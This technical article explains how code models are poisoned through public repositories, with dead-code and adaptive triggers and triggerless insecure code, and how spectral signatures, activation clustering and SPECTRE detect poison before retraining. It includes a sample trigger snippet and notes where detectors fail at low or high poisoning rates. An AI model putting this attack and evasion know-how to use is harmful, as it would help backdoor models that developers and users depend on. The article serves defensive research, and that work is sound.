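# Detecting poisoned training data for code models, and the limits of retraining on the cleaned set

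## How code models are poisoned, and what cleaning the data involves

A code model is a neural network trained on source code. It may complete a half-written line, find the function that answers a query, summarise what a function does, detect defects, or write a program from an English description. Most of its training material comes from public repositories, the online folders where programmers share their projects. Anyone can create one, and data poisoning exploits this openness. An attacker publishes or alters code that a developer may later train on, so that the finished model writes insecure code or misjudges a program in a way the attacker has chosen.

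A common defence is to clean the data by finding and deleting the planted samples, then retrain the model. How well this can work depends on what the planted samples have in common and how few of them an attacker needs.

### From public repositories to a trained model

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model is trained on a very large body of code and text to predict each token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set that resembles the job the model will do. For example, *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained existing language models to complete code in Pharo, a programming language with little public code. The researchers found 748 openly licensed repositories on GitHub and kept 415. They first trained the models on Pharo methods from left to right, which taught them the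 syntax. They then hid parts of the methods and trained the models to fill the gaps, as code completion requires.

For other tasks the fine-tuning set consists of pairs: a function and a sentence describing it for summarisation, a query and the function that answers it for search, and a function and a label for defect detection. CodeSearchNet is a widely used source of pairs, which *CIDR* (2026) describes as about six million functions from GitHub in six programming languages. Scripts collected the functions and matched some of them with their documentation. Eight of the fifteen code models in *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026) had been trained on it. Whoever writes a function in a public repository usually writes its documentation too, so an attacker who controls the repository controls both halves of the pair.

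Newer models go through more training stages. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for coding agents, which are programs that edit files and run commands with little supervision. The team took a general pretrained model and continued its training on web pages, pull requests (changes that contributors propose to a project) and GitHub code in 370 languages, including about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories. It then fine-tuned the model on in-house data, agent sessions that had passed a test by execution, and answers filtered for correctness and security. Strangers wrote most of the data for the continued training, while the team had much closer control over the fine-tuning data. Some developers also derive new data from public code. The corpus in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) includes summaries, tests and translations into other programming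 languages, all based on existing code, and a flaw in the original file could well carry over into them.

Training sets for code models are too large for anyone to read in full. *The Stack v3*, an open dataset from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, lists 43.9 billion files from 224 million repositories. The version meant for training is smaller because filters remove near-copies, machine-generated files, files with very long lines and files with few letters. Another step masks passwords and email addresses. None of these filters tests what the code does, and Hugging Face states in the documentation that the dataset may contain malicious code.

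Some developers use popularity as a stand-in for quality. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) discarded repositories with fewer than ten stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. The Stack v3 requires a minimum number of stars only for copies of other people's projects, but when several files are nearly identical, it keeps the one from the repository with the most stars. Stars are weak evidence of good faith, since they can be faked. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) examined 18,617 repositories with fake star campaigns and about 301,000 accounts involved in them.

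Getting material into a scraped dataset can also be cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, would have cost 60 US dollars. It also pointed out that when a dataset consists of snapshots, a malicious edit stays in any snapshot taken before a moderator reverts it. The crawler for The Stack v3 similarly downloaded one snapshot of each repository and finished in August 2025, so a later correction on GitHub does not by itself change the dataset.

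### What the attacker and the defender can do

Most experiments limit what the attacker can do. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the usual assumptions in *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*. The attacker can write or alter some of the training samples, for instance by uploading them to GitHub, but cannot control how the developer trains the model or change the model afterward. The defender has a dataset that may contain poison, and knows neither the form of the attack nor the poisoning rate, which is the share of samples that are poisoned. Yuan and colleagues do give the defender a few samples known to be clean.

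Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, assume a stronger attacker, who knows the fine-tuning data and the training algorithm and promotes the planted repositories so that they look popular. They still assume the pretrained model is clean when fine-tuning begins, which excludes some attacks. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model that others download and build on) as well as poisoned datasets. Cleaning the fine-tuning data does not fix a poisoned checkpoint. Nor does it remove a backdoor planted in pretraining, which Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed is possible for an agent.

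### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) defines a backdoor as a pair of operations. The first, t, makes a small change to an input x that adds the trigger. The second, r, turns the correct answer y into the answer the attacker wants. The attack succeeds on an input if F(t(x)) = r(y), where F is the model. The attacker's answer can be the same for every input, as when a malware detector passes every program that carries the trigger. It can also build on the correct answer. For example, a summarising model might put a false assurance about safety in front of an otherwise accurate description.

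Triggers in code have to meet a condition that triggers in pictures or prose do not, as *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) points out: the program must still compile. One answer is dead code, which never runs or makes no difference when it does. Here is a harmless illustration:

```python
def average(values):
    if len(values) < 0:
        print("checked")
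    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

A list cannot have a negative length, so the `print` line never runs, and the function returns the same average with or without the check. A person might mistake the two extra lines for clumsy caution. If the training data pairs them with the same wrong answer often enough, the model learns to give that answer whenever they appear.

Researchers distinguish triggers by how much they vary:

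- A fixed trigger is identical in every poisoned sample. The two extra lines above would appear unchanged each time.
- A grammar trigger comes from a small set of rules with some randomness. One sample might have an `if`, another a `while`, and the number and the message would differ as well.
- An adaptive trigger depends on the program around it. The attacker might rename `values` to something else that suits this function, and choose other names for other functions.

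Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi explain why compilers that strip out dead code do not reliably remove dead-code triggers. Compilers run fairly simple checks, and the widely used clang compiler, at its highest optimisation setting, does not detect that sin(x) < −2 is always false. A dedicated Java verifier failed on the same expression. Stripping out dead code also leaves renamed variables in place, because they are not dead code.

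Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor either. In *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) trained the model CodeBERT to summarise functions, using data poisoned with each of the three kinds of trigger at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. With no defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time. On clean test data, the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely its summaries match the reference ones, fell from 17.50 to 16.89 in the worst case, a drop that a developer could easily attribute to chance.

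### Poisoning without a trigger

Triggerless poisoning leaves the inputs unmarked and changes only the answers. For example, the attacker takes a plain request for code and replaces the secure solution with a vulnerable one. A user can then get vulnerable code from the model with an ordinary prompt. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), a review of research on language models and code security, concludes that models trained on data poisoned with insecure code can suggest insecure code to users, and treats this as a realistic risk for software development.

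Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, distinguishes targeted poisoning attacks, which make a model produce outputs the attacker has chosen, from nontargeted ones, which lower its performance in general. Poison Fountain, a campaign Futurism reported on in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. It seems to be a nontargeted attack. The planted code has no trigger to look for, and it is harder to identify because honest programmers also publish plenty of faulty code.

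### Clean-and-retrain, step by step

Clean-and-retrain reached code models from image recognition. In the version that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted, the defender does the following:

1. Train the model on the whole suspect dataset, poison included.
2. Run every training sample through that model, record its representation (the vector of numbers that stands for the sample inside the model) and compute an outlier score, which expresses how far the sample departs from the rest.
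3. Sort the samples by score and delete those at the top.
4. Train the model again on what is left.

The method begins by training a model that will probably have a backdoor, because a model that has learned to respond to the trigger tends to represent the samples containing it in a distinctive way. When Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi scored a simple count of each program's tokens instead of these representations, the poisoned samples did not stand out.

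The third step requires deciding how much to delete. The original rule removes one and a half times the expected poisoning rate, so a defender who expects 5% poison deletes 7.5% of the data. Le and colleagues object that a real defender has no way of knowing the rate, and instead delete a fixed share of the samples, either 10% or 15%. This is more practical but can waste clean data. If only 1% of the data is poisoned, deleting 10% removes at least nine clean samples for each poisoned one, even if the ranking is perfect.

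Training twice also takes more compute, which may be acceptable for a small fine-tuning set but is much less so for a corpus of trillions of tokens. Some detectors skip the first training run. Yuan and colleagues, for example, use a small, separate language model, built from clean code, to look for tokens that seem out of place. The deletion and the final training run are unchanged.

Detectors fall into four broad families. Representation tests examine the vectors inside a trained model. Spectral signatures score each sample along the directions in which the vectors vary most, while activation clustering divides the vectors into two groups and treats one as poisoned. Token tests search the code for words or symbols that look unnatural or that influence the model's answers too strongly. Static analysis checks source code against rules, such as a list of dangerous function calls, without running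 it. Tracing starts from a bad output that a user has reported and works back to the training samples that led to it. Gao and colleagues do this by asking a language model which samples contain the same unsafe logic as the output.

### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of poisoned samples that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Some papers report the false negative rate instead of recall; a false negative rate of 10% means a recall of 90%.

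Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 900 of the poisoned files and misses 100. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 clean files, or 49,950. If the defender deletes all 50,850 flagged files, just under 1.8% of the deleted files (the detector's precision) will have been poisoned.

This can happen even with a good detector. Clean files outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the clean files produces far more flags than a high success rate on the poisoned ones. The next table shows the same detector's results on a million files at other poisoning rates.

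| Poisoning rate | Poisoned files | Caught | Left behind | Clean files deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 66.7% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 47,500 | 48.6% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 0.025% | 250 | 225 | 25 | about 49,990 | 0.4% |

Poisoning rates vary widely across published experiments. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi note that early work on images used 5% and 10%. In most of their attacks, Gao and colleagues mixed 20 poisoned examples with 80,000 clean ones, a rate of about 0.025%. A detector's precision is therefore hard to interpret without the poisoning rate.

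Recall, precision and the false positive rate measure how accurately the poisoned examples were deleted, but not whether the retrained model still has the backdoor. Researchers test for that with the attack success rate, which is how often the model gives the attacker's intended output when someone attempts the attack. If a tester puts the trigger into 200 prompts and the model writes the vulnerable code for 30 of them, the rate is 15%. For triggerless poisoning, the tester uses ordinary prompts of the kind the attacker targeted.

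In the worked case, the retrained model still learns from 100 poisoned files among 949,150. The poisoning rate falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%, but the number of poisoned files left may matter more than their share. Anand cites a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which as few as 250 documents were enough to open a backdoor in a large language model. Gao and colleagues worked with 20 in a much smaller dataset. Whether 100 would be enough depends on the model and the attack, and the defender can only find out by retraining the model and testing it.

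## Two outlier tests from image recognition

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, the two representation tests that later studies of code models borrowed, both date from November 2018. Their inventors designed them for classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, and tested them mostly on small images. In the attacks they studied, the attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to images of one kind and gives them a different label, the target.

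Both tests are still in use. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) applies them to models that write Python. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) uses the 2018 versions instead of newer variants because they remain the usual reference defences.

### Spectral signatures

After such an attack, the samples with the target label form two populations: a large number of correctly labelled pictures and a small number of marked ones. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, separate them with clean-and-retrain. After the first training run, the defender does the following:

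1. Run all the training samples with one label through the network and record the representation R(xᵢ) of each, using one of the later layers.
2. Average these vectors to get the class mean R̄, and subtract it from each vector.
3. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction along which the centred vectors spread out most. It has length one.
4. Give each sample the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
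5. Delete the highest scorers, up to 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of the number of poisoned samples.
6. Do the same for every other label before retraining from scratch.

The last step deletes many clean pictures if the defender does not know which label the attacker chose. Tran and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 training pictures for each of ten labels such as "cat" and "truck". To guard against 250 poisoned pictures, the defender has to delete 375 from every label, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. Tran and colleagues did not face this problem in their experiments because they assumed the target label was known, as Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out.

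### Why the poison can dominate one direction

Tran and colleagues call the condition that the method needs spectral separability. Take a mixture in which a share ε of the samples is poisoned, with ε below one half. Let μ be the mean of the mixture and v the direction in which it varies most. The clean and poisoned samples are ε-spectrally separable if there is some threshold t > 0 for which

- Pr(|(X − μ) · v| > t) < ε when X is a clean sample, and
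- Pr(|(X − μ) · v| < t) < ε when X is a poisoned sample.

Deleting every sample beyond t then removes nearly all the poison, but it may also remove almost as many clean samples as poisoned ones. In this definition, ε is the poison's share of the samples with one label, which can be much larger than its share of the whole training set.

Whether such a threshold exists depends on the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much a set of vectors varies in each direction. Let Δ be the gap between the clean mean and the poisoned mean. The mean of the mixture lies on the line between them, at εΔ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. The clean samples, with weight 1 − ε, therefore add (1 − ε)ε²ΔΔᵀ to the covariance, and the poisoned samples add ε(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. These two terms sum to ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, which gives

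Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms describe the variation within each population. The third term exists only because the populations have different centres, and all of its variance lies along Δ.

Suppose the gap has length 10. The third term then contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75 at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99 at 1%. Suppose also that the clean vectors have a variance of 3 in their most variable direction and 1 along Δ, which is perpendicular to it, and that the poisoned vectors vary in the same way around their own mean.

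At a poisoning rate of 5%, the total variance along Δ is 5.75, which is more than the variance of 3 along the clean data's most variable direction, so v points along Δ. A poisoned sample then scores about 91 on average and a clean one 1.25. At 1%, the total variance along Δ is only 1.99, so v points along the clean data's most variable direction instead. The two populations have the same mean and spread in that direction, so every sample scores 3 on average, and deleting samples by score is no better than deleting them at random. The direction of v switches at a poisoning rate of about 2%.

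In the second case, the poisoned samples still lie ten standard deviations from the clean mean along Δ, but the score measures distance along a different line.

Tran and colleagues prove that if neither population has a variance above σ² in any direction, the two are separable whenever |Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε. With σ² = 3, the guarantee requires a gap of about 19 at a poisoning rate of 5% and about 42 at 1%. It is conservative, since a gap of 10 was enough in the example at 5%, but here too the required gap grows as the poison becomes rarer.

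The algebra does not guarantee a large gap, but one is expected because the mark alone is enough to predict the target label, so amplifying it lowers a network's training loss. The measurements fit this. The method failed on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between pictures obscure the mark. In the network's representations, adding marked images of planes to the "bird" class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

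### Results on CIFAR-10

The attacks in the main experiment marked pictures with a single coloured pixel or a small X or L. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 marked pictures to the 5,000 clean ones that had the target label. They call these rates 5% and 10%, but the marked pictures made up about 0.5% and 1% of the whole training set. The table gives the range over the eight attacks they feature.

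| Poisoned pictures | Recall | Attack success before cleaning | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 77–100% | 74.2–99.8% | 0.0–8.3% |
| 500 | 98.6–100% | 89.8–99.9% | 0.0–8.2% |

The figures of just over 8% come from one attack aimed at the label "cat". They do not indicate a surviving backdoor, because a network trained only on clean data also labels 8.0% of the same marked pictures as cats. In all sixteen runs, attack success after retraining was within one percentage point of a clean network's error rate, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93%.

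Recall was lowest where the backdoor was weakest. Among the attacks that used 250 poisoned pictures, the one that succeeded 74.2% of the time left 57 undetected, the one at 83.3% left 24, and the four above 97% left none. A network that has only partly learned a mark presumably produces a smaller gap between poisoned and clean pictures. Attack success in the first of these runs fell to 2.0% despite the 57 missed pictures.

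Tran and colleagues also tried to make detection harder by merging cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", which increases the variation among the clean samples. The method missed at most six poisoned pictures in any of those runs.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar intuition. A poisoned network may classify both a real speed-limit sign and a marked stop sign as speed-limit signs, but it responds to different features in each, and that difference should appear in its activations (the outputs of its internal units).

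After the first training run, the defender records each example's activations in the last hidden layer and groups them by label. Distances separate points poorly when vectors have very many dimensions, so the defender then reduces each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which represents data as a combination of a few statistically independent signals. Two-means clustering then splits the vectors under each label into two groups. It places two centres among the points, assigns every point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

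Two-means clustering always returns two clusters, even for a label with no poison in it. Chen and colleagues propose three rules for deciding whether one of them is poisoned:

- **Exclusionary reclassification.** Train a new model without the suspect cluster, then have it classify the samples in that cluster. Count how many receive the label they came with (l) and how many receive the most common other label (p). If l/p is below 1, treat the cluster as poisoned.
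- **Relative size.** Treat a cluster as poisoned if it is smaller than the largest share of a label that the attacker could have contributed.
- **Silhouette score.** This number is high when the points sit close to their own cluster and far from the other. Above a threshold of somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15, treat the smaller cluster as poisoned.

The first rule gave the right answer in every case tested, but it requires another training run. The other two need less computation but are less reliable. Clean labels usually split roughly in half, but some split 70 to 30, so a defender who allows for up to a third of a label's data being poisoned would throw away the smaller part of a clean label. Silhouette scores overlapped, with some poisoned labels as low as 0.09 and some clean labels as high as 0.11.

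The clustering was close to perfect. Chen and colleagues report accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, instead of recall alone. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of each label poisoned, the F1 score was 99.96%, which implies a recall above 99.9%. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave an F1 score of 15.8%. On LISA, a set of traffic signs, the method found all the poison with no false alarms when 15% or 33% of the target label was poisoned, and it did equally well on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews with 10% of the negative reviews poisoned. These are large amounts of poison, and on LISA, Chen and colleagues could not implant a backdoor with 10% or less.

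They also did not report an attack success rate after deletion and retraining. To repair the digit model, they gave the poisoned pictures their correct labels and continued training. After 14 passes through the relabelled samples, test error on clean and marked digits together fell from 31–35% for each digit to at most 1.6%. Training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. Relabelling is quick when the right answer is one of ten digits, but someone would have to write the right answer for a poisoned function.

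### Smaller amounts of poison, and SPECTRE

The covariance formula predicts that spectral signatures will fail when poison is scarce, and in *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that they do. SPECTRE is also the name of their own defence. They altered one pixel in pictures of trucks, labelled them "deer", and added varying numbers of them to the 5,000 real deer pictures. Each defence deleted 1.5 times as many pictures as had been planted. The researchers helped the clustering defence by identifying which cluster held more poison, but it deleted a random selection from that cluster instead of the whole of it.

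| Planted | Caught by spectral signatures | Caught by clustering | Caught by SPECTRE | Attack success, no defence | After spectral signatures | After clustering | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 62 | 0 | 2 | 59 | 33.1% | 51.9% | 29.7% | 0.0% |

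With 125 poisoned pictures, spectral signatures deleted only clean pictures, and the attack then worked more often than with no defence. Hayase and colleagues attribute the increase to the loss of clean data. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since deleting 188 clean deer pictures raises the poisoned share of pictures labelled "deer" only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Some of the increase may be chance variation between training runs.

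Results also depended heavily on which labels the attacker used. Hayase and colleagues repeated the test on nine other pairs of labels, with 500 poisoned pictures for each pair, and spectral signatures caught between 195 and 491 of them. Removing most of the poisoned pictures did not always remove the backdoor. In one pair, 41 poisoned pictures remained, and the attack succeeded 4.4% of the time after retraining. In two others, 77 and 83 remained, and the attack succeeded 36% and 68% of the time.

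SPECTRE addresses measurement along the wrong line mainly by whitening the vectors, which means rescaling them so that the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction. In the earlier example at a rate of 1%, whitening reduces the variance along the clean data's most variable direction from 3 to 1 and leaves the variance along Δ at 1.99, so the poison stands out.

To do this, the defender needs the covariance of the clean samples alone. The covariance of all the samples includes the poison's contribution, so whitening with it would scale the variance to 1 in every direction, including Δ. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards points that stretch the data more than expected under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and then recalculates. In a comparison with 125 poisoned pictures, whitening with the ordinary covariance caught 51, while the robust version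 caught nearly all.

For the final ranking, Hayase and colleagues adapt a score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). If h is a whitened vector, S the covariance of all the whitened vectors and ‖S‖ its largest eigenvalue (the variance in the most variable direction), the score is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

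where I is the identity matrix and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and as α grows the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, so that directions with unusually high variance count for more without one of them deciding everything.

The number of samples needed for robust estimation grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 representations have 4,096 dimensions and each label has only about 5,000 samples, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto a smaller number of directions. It chooses the number of directions and the label to clean that give the highest average score. In one test, however, SPECTRE caught only one of 125 poisoned pictures, which carried three different marks between them, and the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after retraining.

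### What the two tests depend on

Both 2018 methods need labels to group the samples. Without them, the differences between cats and trucks would account for most of the variation, and two-means clustering would probably split the data by subject. A model that summarises functions or writes programs produces a sequence of words or tokens, so its training samples have no labels to group them by. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore scored the whole training set together, using several singular vectors instead of one.

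The defender also needs an upper limit on the amount of poison to decide how much data to delete with spectral signatures and to judge clusters with the relative-size rule. Le and colleagues' objection that a real defender does not know the poisoning rate applies here too. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that the defender usually doesn't know the target label either.

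Too much poison can defeat the tests as well. Tamang put a small square on 1%, 5% or 10% of all CIFAR-10 training pictures and gave them all the same label. They then made up 9%, 33% and 50% of that label's samples. Activation clustering caught 92% and 96% of the poison at the two lower rates and none at the highest, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. This is probably because Tamang's program flags a cluster only if it holds at most 35% of a label's samples. Two of five runs on unpoisoned data also flagged about 3% of the pictures.

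Spectral signatures also failed at the highest rate. Tamang measured them by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned sample ranks above a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.93 at the lowest rate, 0.81 at the middle rate and 0.55 at the highest. Because Tamang ranks samples within each label, clean pictures with other labels also fill the top ranks, and even a perfect ordering would reach only about 0.85 at the middle rate and 0.78 at the highest. The middle result is therefore close to the best possible, but the result at the highest rate is well below it.

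Tamang offers no explanation for it, but the derivation above suggests one. When half the samples with a label are poisoned, their mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned populations. Clean and poisoned samples are then equally far from the mean on opposite sides, and squaring the distance removes the sign that distinguishes them.

Finally, the poison has to separate from the clean data inside the network. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) treats this as an assumption that an attacker can work against, and some image attacks do. Other detectors also have to make assumptions of this kind. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature without some knowledge of how the clean data is structured. In code, such a feature might be a logging line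 that one company puts in all its functions. A model could learn to associate that line with the company's style of documentation much as it would learn a trigger.

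## Models that name Java and Python methods: the first test on code

In 2020, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi applied the spectral signature test, previously used on images, to source code. As far as they knew, nobody had yet studied backdoors in neural models of source code. Their models read the body of a method (a named block of code, called a function in Python) and predict its name. The study appeared at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition in 2022.

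### The models and the planted methods

Programmers tend to give methods short, descriptive names, so a method's name briefly summarizes its code. The models write the name one word at a time, and names in the Java data average about three words. The researchers measured ordinary performance with an F1 score based on how many words the predicted and real names share.

They tested two architectures. The first, seq2seq, treats code as a string of tokens. Its encoder reads up to 128 tokens with a recurrent network, which updates a running state after each one, and its decoder then writes the method's name. The second, code2seq, comes from the 2018 paper of the same name by Alon, Levy and colleagues. This architecture parses the method into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of a program nest inside one another. It then samples up to 200 paths between the tree's leaves and turns each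 path into a vector.

Seq2seq and code2seq are both small by current standards. Alon and colleagues' version of code2seq had 37 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Transformers, the architecture behind today's code models, already existed, but code2seq did better than a transformer on the same Java data, with an F1 score of 43.0 against 31.4. Neither seq2seq nor code2seq was pretrained, so the results may not carry over to a model pretrained on a large amount of code before it is trained on poisoned data.

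The Java training set, java-small, held 489,600 methods from nine large open-source projects. The Python set held 408,200 from CodeSearchNet. To poison a set, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi added altered copies of randomly chosen methods and left the originals in place, so each poisoned method had a near-copy with the correct name. Filters for near-copies like those in The Stack v3 might have removed some of the poisoned methods before any detector ran. In the Java set, a poisoning rate of 1% meant about 4,900 poisoned methods, 5% about 25,800, and 10% about 54,400.

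The researchers used two dead-code triggers, one fixed and one built from a grammar, and combined each with two kinds of wrong method name. The static target gave every poisoned method the name "create entry". The dynamic target added "new" to the front of the method's real name, so "get max" became "new get max".

With static targets, the attack succeeded at least 93.6% of the time on both architectures in Java, even at a poisoning rate of 1%, and the grammar trigger worked almost as well as the fixed one. With dynamic targets, it succeeded 26–29% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5% and 59–70% at 10%. On ordinary Java methods, the poisoned models' F1 scores were at most 1.1 points below those of clean models, and some were higher.

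In Python, dynamic attacks on seq2seq succeeded less than 19% of the time, even with 10% poisoning. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi suggest that the task is harder in Python, which usually has no type declarations. They also use a strict measure, in which an attack succeeds only if the model writes "new" followed by exactly the name it would have given the same method without the trigger. If the model adds "new" but changes another word, the attack counts as a failure, so the low figures may understate how well the models learned the trigger.

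### Scoring along ten directions

Instead of the single direction that Tran and colleagues used, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi scored the whole training set along the top k directions. If V is the matrix whose rows are the top k singular vectors, the outlier score of a method x is

s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̄)Vᵀ‖

where R(x) is the method's representation and R̄ the average over the training set. To compute it, the defender projects the centred vector on each of the k directions, squares the projections, adds them up and takes the square root. With k = 1, the score ranks samples exactly as the original one does.

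The researchers used several directions because a trigger in code changes the structure of a program and may show up in many dimensions of the representation, whereas the image triggers were single pixels or tiny shapes. The covariance example from the image tests suggests another benefit, which is that the poison only has to be among the top k sources of variation, not the largest. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the direction of greatest spread came from the clean data, and both populations scored 3 on average. If the gap between the two populations lies along the second direction, then with k = 2 the squared score averages about 102 for a poisoned sample and about 4 for a clean one.

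Each extra direction also adds ordinary variation to every score, so a larger k is not always better. In the experiments, recall often rose sharply as k increased from 1, especially for context vectors (explained below) and at low poisoning rates, but it did not rise steadily. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi chose k = 10 to balance performance and computation, and later studies widely adopted that setting. But *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that, with CodeBERT and CodeT5, ten or more directions helped at a poisoning rate of 1% but not at 5% or 10%. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) found no significant gain in precision from using more than one direction on a code-completion transformer.

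### Choosing a representation for a program

An image classifier produces one vector per picture at each layer, so the defender only has to choose a layer. A model that names methods produces many vectors for each method, and some show the trigger much more clearly than others.

The encoder output is a single vector for the whole method. In seq2seq, it is the state of the recurrent network after the last token. Context vectors come from attention, the mechanism by which the decoder draws on different parts of the code for each word of the name. If z₁ to zₙ are the encoder's vectors for the parts of the code, the context vector for word t is

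cₜ = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ

where the weights α add up to one and change from word to word. A three-word name therefore has at least three context vectors.

The next table gives recall for six choices of vector on seq2seq in Java.

| Vector scored | Static, fixed, 5% | Static, grammar, 5% | Dynamic, fixed, 10% | Dynamic, grammar, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token embedding | 3.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
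| Encoder output | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| All context vectors | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 93.7% |
| Average context vector | 100% | 100% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| All decoder states | 100% | 100% | 24.0% | 53.0% |
| Average decoder state | 100% | 100% | 29.0% | 37.6% |

Token embeddings are the vectors the model uses for individual tokens before it combines them. Their average caught less of the poison than random deletion would, which is 7.5% when deleting 7.5% of the data and 15% when deleting 15%. Token counts also failed. Words such as `if` and `print` appear throughout ordinary code, and a trigger changes a method's vocabulary far less than methods already differ from one another. An embedding is also the same wherever its token occurs, so it cannot represent that a particular combination of tokens leads to "create entry". The later layers have to represent that combination for the model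 to predict the attacker's answer.

Averaging over the decoder's steps probably failed on dynamic targets because they add only one word to an otherwise ordinary name, so the average dilutes that word's vector with several unremarkable ones. A static target changes every word of the name, which shifts the whole average.

### How much poison the test caught

In the main experiments, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi deleted the top-scoring 1.5ε of the data, where ε was the true poisoning rate, and retrained. The table shows the Java results, with recall first in each cell and attack success after retraining second.

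| Target and trigger | Rate | Seq2seq, encoder output | Seq2seq, context vectors | Code2seq, encoder output | Code2seq, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, fixed | 1% | 99.6% / 0% | 0% / 99.9% | 0% / 92.2% | 64.5% / 88.6% |
| Static, fixed | 5% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 17.6% / 97.8% | 96.9% / 2.2% |
| Static, grammar | 1% | 3.9% / about 98% | 0% / 98.0% | 0% / 93.9% | 34.2% / 92.8% |
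| Static, grammar | 5% | 99.9% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 6.0% / 97.9% | 96.0% / 31.6% |
| Dynamic, fixed | 5% | 48.2% / 24.9% | 99.8% / 0% | 12.9% / 26.2% | 96.7% / 2.9% |
| Dynamic, fixed | 10% | 97.2% / 0.4% | 98.6% / 0% | 31.9% / 65.3% | 97.7% / 20.3% |
| Dynamic, grammar | 5% | 98.6% / 0% | 6.7% / 26.6% | 4.1% / 26.5% | 93.0% / 2.9% |
| Dynamic, grammar | 10% | 99.0% / 0% | 93.7% / 16.0% | 27.1% / 61.2% | 97.6% / 0.1% |

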